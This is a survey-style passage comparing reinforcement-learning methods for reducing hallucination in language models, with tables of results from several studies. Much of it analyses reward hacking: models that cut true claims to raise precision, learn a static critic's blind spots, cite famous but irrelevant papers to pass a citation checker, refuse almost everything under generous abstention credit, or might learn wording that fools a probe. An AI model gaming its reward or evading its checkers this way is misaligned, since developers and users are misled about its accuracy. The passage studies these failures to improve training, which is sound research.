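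The result doesn't carry over directly to biographies. *KuaFu*'s judge had the complete source for every answer, but no source covers everything about a person. Many of the original errors probably came from text blurred by compression, and the generator could learn when not to trust what it had read. Hui and colleagues also tested only one reward for hallucination, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weighted penalties worked better than a pass-or-fail reward.

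### What large companies have published

Several of these methods come from large companies. Researchers at Meta developed the graded reward with a relevance term and worked on FenCE with Carnegie Mellon University. Wang and colleagues worked with Xiaomi, and *MARCH* comes from Alibaba. Neither these methods nor Tencent's *KuaFu* trains a critic to select claims for an outside verifier to confirm. Only *KuaFu* is described as part of a working product, which Tencent had used for ten months in advertising and recommendations. The other experiments used open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They don't show how any company trains its main assistant or what rewards OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use against hallucination.

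### Where the differences come from

These methods can't be ranked by their final scores, because the tests differ too much. Before any training, Qwen3-8B had a precision of 65.3% on RLAC's eight-sentence biographies but only 23.8% on those of Chen and colleagues. The people, the prompts and the verifiers were all different. On FActScore's biography prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.9% when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore, and 48.7% when Wen and colleagues used a FActScore pipeline. This 23-point difference between scoring methods is about as large as the average gain from Meta's training.

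Comparisons within a single study are more informative. FenCE's results show that a better verifier helps and that revising the answers helps more. In Meta's study, adding a relevance term to the reward raised the win rate. The reward rule probably also explains most of the binary reward's lead on short questions, because the binary reward scores abstaining as highly as a correct answer.

The critic's contribution is harder to identify, because RLAC differs from FactTune-FS in two ways. It checks only the claims the critic selects, and it requires all of them to pass. The selection explains why RLAC makes fewer checks, but its lead of one to four points in precision could come from the critic's choices, the stricter rule or chance. A run that applied the strict rule to every claim would help separate these explanations.

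| Method and model | Check and reward | Main factual result | Length and refusals | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAC*, Qwen3-8B | Four claims selected by a critic; all must pass | Biography precision 65.3% → 88.9% | 34.5 → 27.4 claims | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Whole answer; 0 for any contradiction | Wrong claims in biographies 76.2% → 45.8% | 30.0 → 13.6 claims; abstains on 55% of PopQA | Ten-test average 61.6 → 62.2 |
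| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Every claim; precision plus relevance | Precision on six tests 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 supported claims | 54.4% win rate against the untrained model |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Every claim; all must have support, with penalties for thin or garbled text | Flawless biographies 5.0% → 44.2%, including refusals | 16.6 → 8.0 claims; about 30% refusals | AIME 2025 50.0% → 47.5% |
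| Wen and colleagues (RLFH), Llama-3.1-8B | Every claim; a separate reward for each | Biography precision 48.7% → 55.8% | Answers 84% → 79% of biography prompts | Factual tests only |
| Xie and colleagues (FenCE), Llama3-8B | Every claim; DPO on ranked and revised answers | Biography precision 51.0% → 65.4% | 17.8 → 20.4 correct claims; more refusals for obscure people | Factual tests only |
| Li and colleagues (*MARCH*), Llama-3.1-8B | Every important number; −1 for any mismatch | Facts Grounding 57.1% → 85.2% | Fewer numbers checked as training went on | Question answering 19.3% → 35.7% |
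| Hui and colleagues (*KuaFu*), Qwen3-4B | Whole answer; weighted penalties for four error types | Answers with a fabrication 33.5% → 4.5% | Missed items up 1.5 points; completeness about level | User profiling about level |

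## How the reward can rise without the answers becoming truer

Most of the methods compared above raised precision partly by reducing the number of claims in the answers. If a reward only penalises errors, training can remove true claims along with false ones while the score keeps rising.

### Saying less

Wu and colleagues tested this in *RLAC* by freezing the critic, so that only the generator learned. The table gives average counts for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B.

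| Critic | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | 4.0 |
| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 3.3 |

The static critic scored 0.008 higher on precision, the paper's main metric. That difference is half the standard deviation between repeated runs of RLAC, so the two critics are about equal on this measure.

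The generator trained with the static critic made 8.3 fewer false claims per biography than the untrained model, and 1.9 fewer true ones. Wu and colleagues argue that the critic inflated precision by cutting claims, without a real improvement in accuracy. The counts only partly support this. Cutting claims at random would have left precision near 0.62, so the generator must have learned which of its claims were doubtful.

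The adversarial critic's advantage is that its generator gives more detail. That generator made 3.8 more true claims per biography than the static critic's, but also 1.1 more false ones. The extra detail is worth having unless a false claim does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. It might suit a casual reader but not a patient looking up a dose. The difference in true claims is probably not due to chance, since RLAC's count varied by only about 0.3 between repeated runs, but Wu and colleagues report only one run with the static critic.

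*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a more extreme case. After a model was retrained with FAITH, a method built around short factual questions, the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3, and they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. The model still had the highest precision of the six compared, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. Its answers had already shrunk during supervised training on short reference answers, and reinforcement learning did not lengthen them. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10.1% if answers without claims counted as 0, and 78.1% if those answers were excluded.

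### Learning the critic's habits

A static critic keeps looking for the same kinds of error, so the generator can raise its reward by avoiding only those kinds. In the biography experiments, the share of accusations that failed rose quickly to about 81% with the static critic and more slowly to about 60% with the adversarial critic.

The critic's accusations should fail more often as answers improve, so a high failure rate alone doesn't show that the generator is evading the critic. But late in training, the static critic may have done no better than chance. Even so, the final test biographies contained about the same share of false claims with either critic.

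The programming experiments show clearer signs of evasion. Over three rounds, the share of the static critic's test inputs that exposed a bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the adversarial critic's stayed above 39%. If bugs had simply become rarer, scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, should have improved noticeably. They rose by only 0.6 points, to 92.1%, with the static critic and by 1.8 points, to 93.3%, with the adversarial one. Wu and colleagues also found that the static critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and that the generator was simplifying its programs instead of fixing them. The HumanEval scores are weak evidence, however, because the set has 164 problems and the gap between the two critics is only two problems.

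Research on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, has found the same weakness. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), final performance was lower with a frozen critic than with an updated one. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the frozen critic looked strong at first, but progress then slowed and the version with an updated critic overtook it. According to the paper, later mistakes are subtler and the old critiques no longer fit them. A short experiment could therefore make a frozen critic look adequate. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* gives a second reason to update the critic: a stronger generator can use advice that was too difficult for an earlier version.

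Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, measured the effect on agents built around Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They left the model unchanged and improved its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. In each round, their system examined failed attempts, listed criteria describing the agent's weaknesses, and used the most informative ones to decide what to change. The table gives average success rates over five kinds of task.

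| Criteria used to improve the harness | Tasks used for improvement | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, no improvement | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| No criteria | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| First list, frozen | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| List updated each round | 62.4% | 53.7% |

On new tasks, the frozen list barely improved on the original harness. Its average was also slightly below the average with no criteria, but this result is fragile because it depends on large losses in two kinds of task, office work and coding. The frozen list did better than no list on the other three. The advantage of updating the list is much clearer, since the updated list beat the frozen one on all five kinds of task.

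An outdated critic should do less harm in RLAC than outdated criteria did in the harness experiments. Those criteria directly determined what to change, whereas RLAC's verifier checks the critic's claims of error before they affect the reward.

### Errors that are harder to notice

As with self-critique, when training removes the errors a checker can find, a larger proportion of the remaining errors are ones it misses. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that answer questions about images, with people as the checkers.

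Researchers first measured how easily people notice different errors. Five volunteers judged each statement against its image within 20 seconds. A false statement counted as obvious if at least 80% of them judged it correctly. It counted as elusive if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but the median time was over 12 seconds. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden is elusive if the image doesn't show what it's made of. The dataset has 1,114 obvious cases, 715 elusive ones and 899 without a hallucination.

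Pang and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They had each version of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, describe the same images, and selected 100 sentences containing errors from each version. Ten people judged whether the sentences matched the images, without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Accuracy on obvious cases | Accuracy on elusive cases | Errors people noticed | Average time |
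|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
| Reward for correct answers | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| The same, with larger penalties for elusive errors | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

The ordinary reward made the model more accurate, but people noticed a smaller share of its remaining errors. This could happen without the model learning to hide anything, because training cut errors by 58% on obvious cases and only 36% on elusive ones, leaving a larger share of elusive errors.

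The total number of unnoticed errors probably still fell. Multiplying the model's error rate on all questions by the share of errors people missed gives about 12% before training and 9% after. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from questions and the detection rates from descriptions. With 100 sentences per version, the fall from 70% to 60% could also be due to chance. The 17-point gap between the two trained versions is firmer evidence.

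Their remedy makes the penalty for an error depend on how hard it is to notice. The reward is

$$R = C - \kappa\,(1-a)(1-C)$$

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* is the share of people who judged that case correctly. If $\kappa$ is 1, a wrong answer costs 0.2 when 80% of people judged the case correctly and 0.8 when only 20% did. The program raises $\kappa$ when the weighted error rate exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it when the rate is below the limit. Across the three models, accuracy on elusive cases was 5.8 to 9.7 points higher than with the ordinary reward.

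RLAC may have a similar effect on biographies, because its rewards discourage only errors that the critic names and that Wikipedia contradicts or fails to support. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people find the remaining errors harder to spot. A developer could adapt the weighted penalty by giving extra weight to the kinds of false claim the critic usually misses. A more thorough verifier, or people, would first have to find a sample of those claims.

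### Meeting the letter of the check

A verifier can also be accurate about something that is only part of what the developer wants. A Stanford student project by Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for citing references that exist. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote answers to medical questions from memory, and a program searched for each reference in two scholarly indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex. The reward was

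$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where *N* is the number of references, *k* the number of sentences without a citation and |*S*| the total number of sentences. An answer without references earned −1.

Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. By step 750, the share of references that were hallucinated had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of verified references had risen from 168 to 287. By step 1,479, the hallucinated share had risen again to 79.7%. A smaller model also peaked at step 750, and lowering the learning rate or holding it constant made little difference. Goyal suspects that the model drifted too far from its original version and lost some of its memory of real papers. The later increase in hallucinated references is small enough to be chance,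 so the experiment is stronger evidence that further training stopped helping than that it did harm.

The program compares a citation's title, authors, year and journal with the index, but it doesn't check the claim or the paper's contents. A real paper therefore earns the same reward whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or concerns something else. One test question was about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes. Before training, the model cited a study on that subject. Afterwards, it shifted towards better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Famous papers are easier to remember accurately, so citing them is more likely to earn the reward.

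The model also gave DOIs, the permanent identifiers that link directly to papers, for only 14% of its references, down from 54%. Goyal regards this as more careful citing, and a missing DOI is better than one that leads to the wrong paper. But readers also lost the detail that makes a reference easiest to check.

Goyal checked for reward hacking in six ways and concluded that the gain was genuine. Most of the checks support that, including those for repeated references and for several citations in one sentence. But one of the two he considers most decisive is weak, because it compares the number of references in positively rewarded answers before and after training, and there were only about three such answers out of 160 before training and four after.

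The model could also have earned a higher reward by citing nothing, but it didn't exploit this loophole. If every sentence has a citation and a share *v* of the references is real, the reward is 3*v* − 2. This is lower than the −1 for citing nothing whenever *v* is less than a third. Even at the best checkpoint, less than a quarter of the references were real and the average reward was −1.31. The model still gave about 7.7 references per answer. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, and answers without references may have been too rare.

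### Comparing the remedies

**Fixed length.** RLAC's prompt specifies the number of sentences, which prevents three-word biographies. But the model can still put less in each sentence, and with the static critic the number of claims per sentence fell by about a third. In a DPO experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, so that the preferred answer couldn't win by being much shorter. Precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 25.7. But the answers seemed less useful when judged by GPT-4o, which preferred them to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

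**Rewards for informativeness** counter short answers but encourage padding. Even the precision term in the reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues slightly favours length, because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. At 80% precision, an answer with four claims earns 0.64 and one with 24 earns 0.77. Their relevance term raised the win rate in their own experiments but had no measurable benefit in the smaller rerun in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where it contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. In the same paper, when irrelevant claims no longer counted as successes, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions for every model that gave long answers.

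**Credit for admitting ignorance.** The size of the credit determines when refusing becomes the better choice. If a correct answer earns *a*, a wrong one *b* and a refusal *r*, refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below

$$\frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

The schemes differ widely on this point.

| Scheme, short questions | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Refusing is better below |
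|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Binary reward of Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

KnowRL shows how generous credit can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its published model answered nine of 500 questions correctly before training and only two after. Its score still rose, because the score leaves out refusals, which increased from 10.2% to 93.0%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced this gain in score, from 2.0% to 5.7%.

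But the credit alone doesn't determine how often the model refuses. In four new training runs with KnowRL's reward, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time, while in a fifth, which used preliminary supervised training and a lower learning rate, it refused 0.2% of the time. The binary reward gives the strongest incentive to refuse, but its KL penalty kept the model answering nearly half the PopQA questions.

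**Retraining the critic** directly addresses evasion, and the comparisons above suggest that it also preserves detail. It takes more resources than the other remedies, and it can't correct the verifier's mistakes. A developer may not need to retrain the critic in every round. Occasionally checking a few randomly chosen claims would show how often random accusations succeed, and a critic that does no better than that needs retraining.

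Grading with a tool not used in training can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their own fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which uses different models from the fast version to extract and judge claims. They also used Llama-3.1-8B to judge relevance in training and GPT-4o in testing. This guards against the quirks of one model, but it is less useful against faults that both versions of VeriScore share, since both follow the same procedure and rely on Google Search.

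Measured precision can depend more on the source of evidence than on the training method. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The paper also scored each method's answers with the other methods' rewards, which often gave conflicting results. The untrained model's answers even scored higher on FLAME's reward than those of the model trained with FLAME.

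The same study trained five methods on one 8-billion-parameter model and graded them all the same way. None was significantly better than the untrained model, except for FAITH's very short answers and one small gain on biographies. Each method had only one run, with a smaller training budget than in its original paper, so larger gains may be possible.

Deciding when to stop training also requires a separate set of questions. Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions used for the final result, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was. Chen, Yan and colleagues used one set of tasks to find weaknesses, a second to decide whether to accept each change, and a third only for the final test.

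## Questions that no outside source can settle

Separate test questions and grading tools help only if someone can look up the answers. Nobody can look up whether a speaker meant "Nice job" as praise or sarcasm, or whether a particular reader should accept a job offer. Other questions have a definite answer that nobody has published, such as where a little-known engineer worked in 1987.

When no outside source can check an answer, developers have tried basing the reward on four other signals: a critic's results on checkable tasks, evidence in the user's input, the effect of a critique on the revised answer, and signs of uncertainty inside the model. Each provides information beyond the model's agreement with itself, but none can establish a fact that is missing from both the input and the model.

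### A critic trained where answers can be checked

Kimi K2 is a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-critique reward for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. It works as a loop:

1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trains the model on preference data, so that it can act as a critic.
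2. The model writes several answers to a general prompt.
3. The same model compares the answers in pairs, using written rubrics, and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. The model also attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the critic as the generator changes.

The outside check on the critic is therefore its record on tasks with verifiable answers. Moonshot expects better judgement on those tasks to carry over to tasks that can't be verified, and it lists factuality among the qualities the reward should improve. But the report doesn't measure this. It neither compares an updated critic with a frozen one nor tests how often the critic prefers a true answer to a false one.

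The published benchmark scores don't show whether the self-critique reward reduces hallucination. Kimi K2 scored 88.5% on Facts Grounding, compared with 86.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had a hallucination rate of 1.1% on a test of summaries. Both tests measure faithfulness to supplied documents, and Moonshot trained a separate judge model for that. The judge flags sentences that make factual claims without support in the context, and its output is used as another reward. Since Moonshot modelled the judge on the Facts Grounding evaluation, the judge may explain much of the high score on that test.

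Kimi K2 answered 31.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. The Kimi K2 report doesn't divide the other 69% into wrong answers and refusals, a distinction that a test of factual honesty would need.

The skills that carry over may also be the wrong ones for checking facts. A critic trained on algebra can learn to follow an argument step by step and notice contradictions, but it doesn't learn facts such as when a fire chief left his post. Xiao and colleagues' critic did carry over from one set of factual questions to another, but both sets came with retrieved passages. To measure transfer from mathematics to facts, researchers could compare a critic trained on mathematics with one trained on factual questions, counting each critic's misses and false alarms on factual questions with known answers that neither had trained on.

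The rubrics could make hallucination worse. The three core rubrics cover clarity, conversation and an objective tone, but not truth. Moonshot acknowledges that its rules penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. An answer that states a doubtful claim without hedging can therefore beat one that hedges the same claim.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the prompt instead. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and a second model writes code to check requirements such as length, format and specific phrases. During training, the reward combines the rubric score, the results of the code checks and a judge's overall rating.

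This method improved instruction following and writing. For example, it raised Qwen3-4B's score on a creative writing benchmark from 59.4 to 79.8. But the code can't check whether a statement is true, and the judge that applies the rubric doesn't look anything up. If a rubric asks for concrete examples, an invented example could satisfy it. The only result on factuality is for the reward itself, which ranked answers correctly in 79.5% of cases on the factuality part of a benchmark, compared with 76.8% for the same judge without the rubrics and code. Weng and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models hallucinate less.

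### Evidence in the input

When no reference work can settle an interpretation, the clip or text being interpreted may still contain evidence for it. Ong and colleagues use this evidence in a method called RLCE, published in October 2026. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes four answers to a question about a video clip or a conversation, and the program merges those that mean the same thing. For each pair of different answers, a frozen copy of the original model writes tests, which are observable facts that would favour one answer over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words.

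The frozen copy then checks each test against the clip or text, without seeing the candidate answers, and replies yes, no or unknown. The score of answer *a* is

$$V(a) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t \in T^+(a)} z(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t \in T^-(a)} z(t)$$

where $T^+(a)$ contains the tests that favour *a*, $T^-(a)$ contains those that favour its rivals, and *z(t)* is 1 if the input satisfies test *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The numbers $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the tests on each side, leaving out any that the model couldn't decide.

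Suppose the clip satisfies one of three tests for praise and all three for sarcasm. Praise then scores 1/3 − 1, or about −0.67, and sarcasm scores +0.67. Each answer of "sarcasm" gets 1 and the others get 0, even if three of the four answers are "praise".

Ignoring the vote has a clear benefit. Ong and colleagues tried rewarding agreement with the majority in a separate experiment, in which the models trained on the unlabelled test questions. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects preferences a user expressed earlier in a conversation, this reward reduced accuracy from 44.7% to 36.5% with four answers per question and to 18.3% with sixteen. RLCE raised accuracy to 73.7%.

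In the main experiment, the models trained on separate unlabelled questions. The table shows the average changes in score over three runs. For the self-judgement column, the frozen copy simply judged whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Self-judgement | *RLAC* rerun | RLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (why people in videos act as they do) | 55.25 | +2.08 | +1.50 | +3.23 |
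| MOSEI (a speaker's sentiment) | 64.86 | +2.49 | +2.29 | +6.07 |
| UR-FUNNY (whether a remark is a joke) | 63.11 | −2.67 | −1.15 | +6.35 |
| PrefEval (a user's preferences) | 44.72 | +2.01 | +10.55 | +30.66 |

RLCE did best on all four, although its lead over self-judgement on IntentQA is within the variation between runs. The same frozen model gave the verdicts in all three methods, so asking it about specific evidence seems to work better than asking whether an answer is right.

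In a single run on PrefEval, accuracy was also higher when the program wrote new tests for the model's latest answers (77.8%) than when it kept the first set (46.6%). On MOSEI, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, the difference was only 2.3 points. The advantage of new tests fits the earlier evidence on frozen critics.

### Why the rerun is a weak test of RLAC

Ong and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B as the validator in their *RLAC* rerun because neither Wikipedia nor a running program could settle the claims in these benchmarks. The validator received the clip and the transcript, but these don't state whether a remark is a joke, so the verdict depended on how the model interpreted them. If Qwen tends to take deadpan humour seriously, the generator, the critic and the validator all start with that tendency, and there is no outside source to contradict them.

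The answers were also much shorter than RLAC's biographies. Each had only a label or brief answer and one to three sentences of justification, which gave the critic few claims to choose from. The critic could also attack the justification, while the benchmarks mostly score the label or short answer. An answer could therefore lose its reward for misdescribing a gesture even if its label was correct, or keep its reward despite a wrong label if the description was careful.

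The critic also had less training. In each round, Ong and colleagues trained it on at most 600 of the 4,608 available generator answers, to keep the amount of computing comparable with that of the other methods. They also replaced DPO with GRPO. In other respects they tried to be fair to RLAC, for example by giving it more video frames than they gave RLCE.

On the three video benchmarks, the rerun did about as well as direct self-judgement. The 1.15-point loss on UR-FUNNY means little because it amounts to about three of the test's 224 clips. On PrefEval, where the evidence is usually in the text of the conversation, RLAC gained much more than self-judgement did, so the critic may still help when the validator has clear evidence to read. But the experiment can't show how RLAC compares with RLCE on factual claims, because no version of the experiment used an actual outside source and none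 of the benchmarks counts false statements in long answers.

With twelve tests per question, RLCE's verdict was right for 69% of MOSEI examples and 66% of UR-FUNNY examples, so about a third of the rewards went to the wrong answer. When up to 40% of the tests supported the wrong answer, the combined verdict was still right at least 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell sharply above 40%. Ong and colleagues warn that the method can entrench the original model's assumptions about what behaviour means, because no human annotator corrects them.

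RLCE also needs evidence to examine. If a user asks the model to write a biography from memory, the prompt contains only a name, so the tests would have to rely on the model's own recall, which may be wrong.

### Whether the critique helps

For advice and creative writing, the practical question may be whether a critique makes the answer better. Since a second attempt can improve an answer by itself, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026, uses a reward called TAIScore that looks at more than the final quality. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things:

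- whether the critique identifies a real weakness
- whether the generator followed it
- whether the answer improved in that respect
- whether the critique and revision stayed true to the prompt

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward.

In the researchers' preliminary tests, larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated higher, but those critiques barely improved the revisions. A larger generator made better use of the same critique, so the researchers fit the critic to the generator.

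The table gives scores on WritingBench for Qwen3-8B after training on revisions that each critic had prompted.

| Critic | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, frozen | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 75.18 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for better final answers | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 |
| The same, retrained as the generator changed | 76.72 |

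The differences between critics are small, but the experiment includes a useful control. Before the generator was trained, revising an answer without a critique raised its score by 0.97, revising it with a critique of a different answer raised it by 0.55, and revising it with the matching critique raised it by 2.78. Most of the benefit therefore came from the critique's comments on that particular answer. The puzzle experiments of Stechly and colleagues gave reason to doubt this.

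People also preferred the generator trained with the updated critic to the one trained with the fixed critic, by 36 to 5 on 50 writing prompts, with most of the others tied.

The external check here is another model's opinion of what counts as an improvement. To test whether the scores depended on that model, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. Both judges chose the same best revision out of four for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect one judge's quirks, but two language models can share a factual error or a bias toward confident detail. DeepSeek's meta-verification has a similar weakness, although it started from experts' ratings.

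The closest thing to a factual result comes from research reports, where the share of reference points that the reports contradicted fell from 1.15% to 1.03%. That drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated measurements. The measure also misses invented claims that the reference points don't cover.

Rewarding useful critiques could even encourage hallucination. Suppose the critique of an essay on a village school is that it lacks specific enrolment figures. That may be a real weakness, but the generator may respond by inventing plausible numbers. The essay would then seem better to a judge that can't check them. For open-ended writing with factual content, anything the revision adds would need a separate check.

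### Reading the model's own signals

A model may carry signs of doubt that don't appear in what it writes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) use these signs as a reward against hallucination. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from these activations whether a claim is false.

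Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers to questions on subjects like biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them using web search. They then trained two probes on the resulting labels. One finds the claims in an answer, and the other estimates from Gemma's activations how likely each claim is to be a hallucination.

If the estimate is high enough, the program asks Gemma, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, which also learned from Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is

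$$R = R_{\text{legible}} \cdot R_{\text{relevant}} \cdot R_{\text{probe}}$$

where the original Gemma judges whether the response is legible and on topic, and the probe estimates whether it properly deals with the error. Reinforcement learning then trains Gemma to produce better retractions and corrections.

The rewards are therefore still ultimately based on web search, but Gemini does the searching before reinforcement learning starts, and the probes replace it after that. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had searched the web during training.

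They report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. That figure describes the whole system, including the probes and a step that generates 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and selects one. It has three parts:

- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft.
- 35 points come from inserting retractions and corrections as the answer is being written, which makes the model more careful in the rest of the text.
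- 13 points come from the errors that these insertions fix or withdraw, after subtracting any new ones.

Training alone therefore accounts for much less of the reduction than the headline figure, since the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and insertions. The 10% drop in first-draft errors is still interesting, because the reward applied only to how the model handled flagged claims. Unlike most of the models compared earlier, this one didn't achieve the drop by saying less. Its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training. With insertions, the average was 59.1.

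The probes also outperformed the model's written self-critique. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma rate 256 possible responses to each error on a scale from 1 to 10. Choosing responses by these ratings instead of by the probes lowered the success rate by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its errors that its ratings don't reflect.

### What the probes miss

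In the full system, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were real hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. So out of every 100 hallucinations, about 12 were corrected, 20 were retracted, 24 were caught but left unresolved, and 44 were missed.

If one claim in five were false, the probes would flag about 13 out of 100 claims, and 11 of those would be false. About nine of the 87 unflagged claims, or roughly one in ten, would also be false.

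Some of those misses are probably falsehoods that the model believes. If Gemma has learned a wrong date as firmly as a right one, its activations may look much the same for both, with no sign of uncertainty for the probe to detect. The probe could still catch some of these errors, because it was trained on web-checked labels and could learn that certain kinds of claim, such as exact dates for obscure people, are often wrong. But that only helps with kinds of error that were common in its training data. Prasad and colleagues don't report how many of the missed errors were confident ones, and some may be claims that the first probe failed to find.

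The probes may also learn to reject the kinds of true claims that Gemini's web searches couldn't confirm. Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels, so some of the measured improvement could come from Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Training against a probe can also teach a model to evade it. The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn wording that raises the probes' scores without making the text more accurate. The researchers saw no sign of this after 360 training steps, but say it might appear with more training.

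They suggest sending a claim to a more expensive verifier when the probe's score is uncertain. This would use web searches efficiently, but the verifier would seldom check a falsehood in which the model has high confidence, because the probe would pass it with a confident score.
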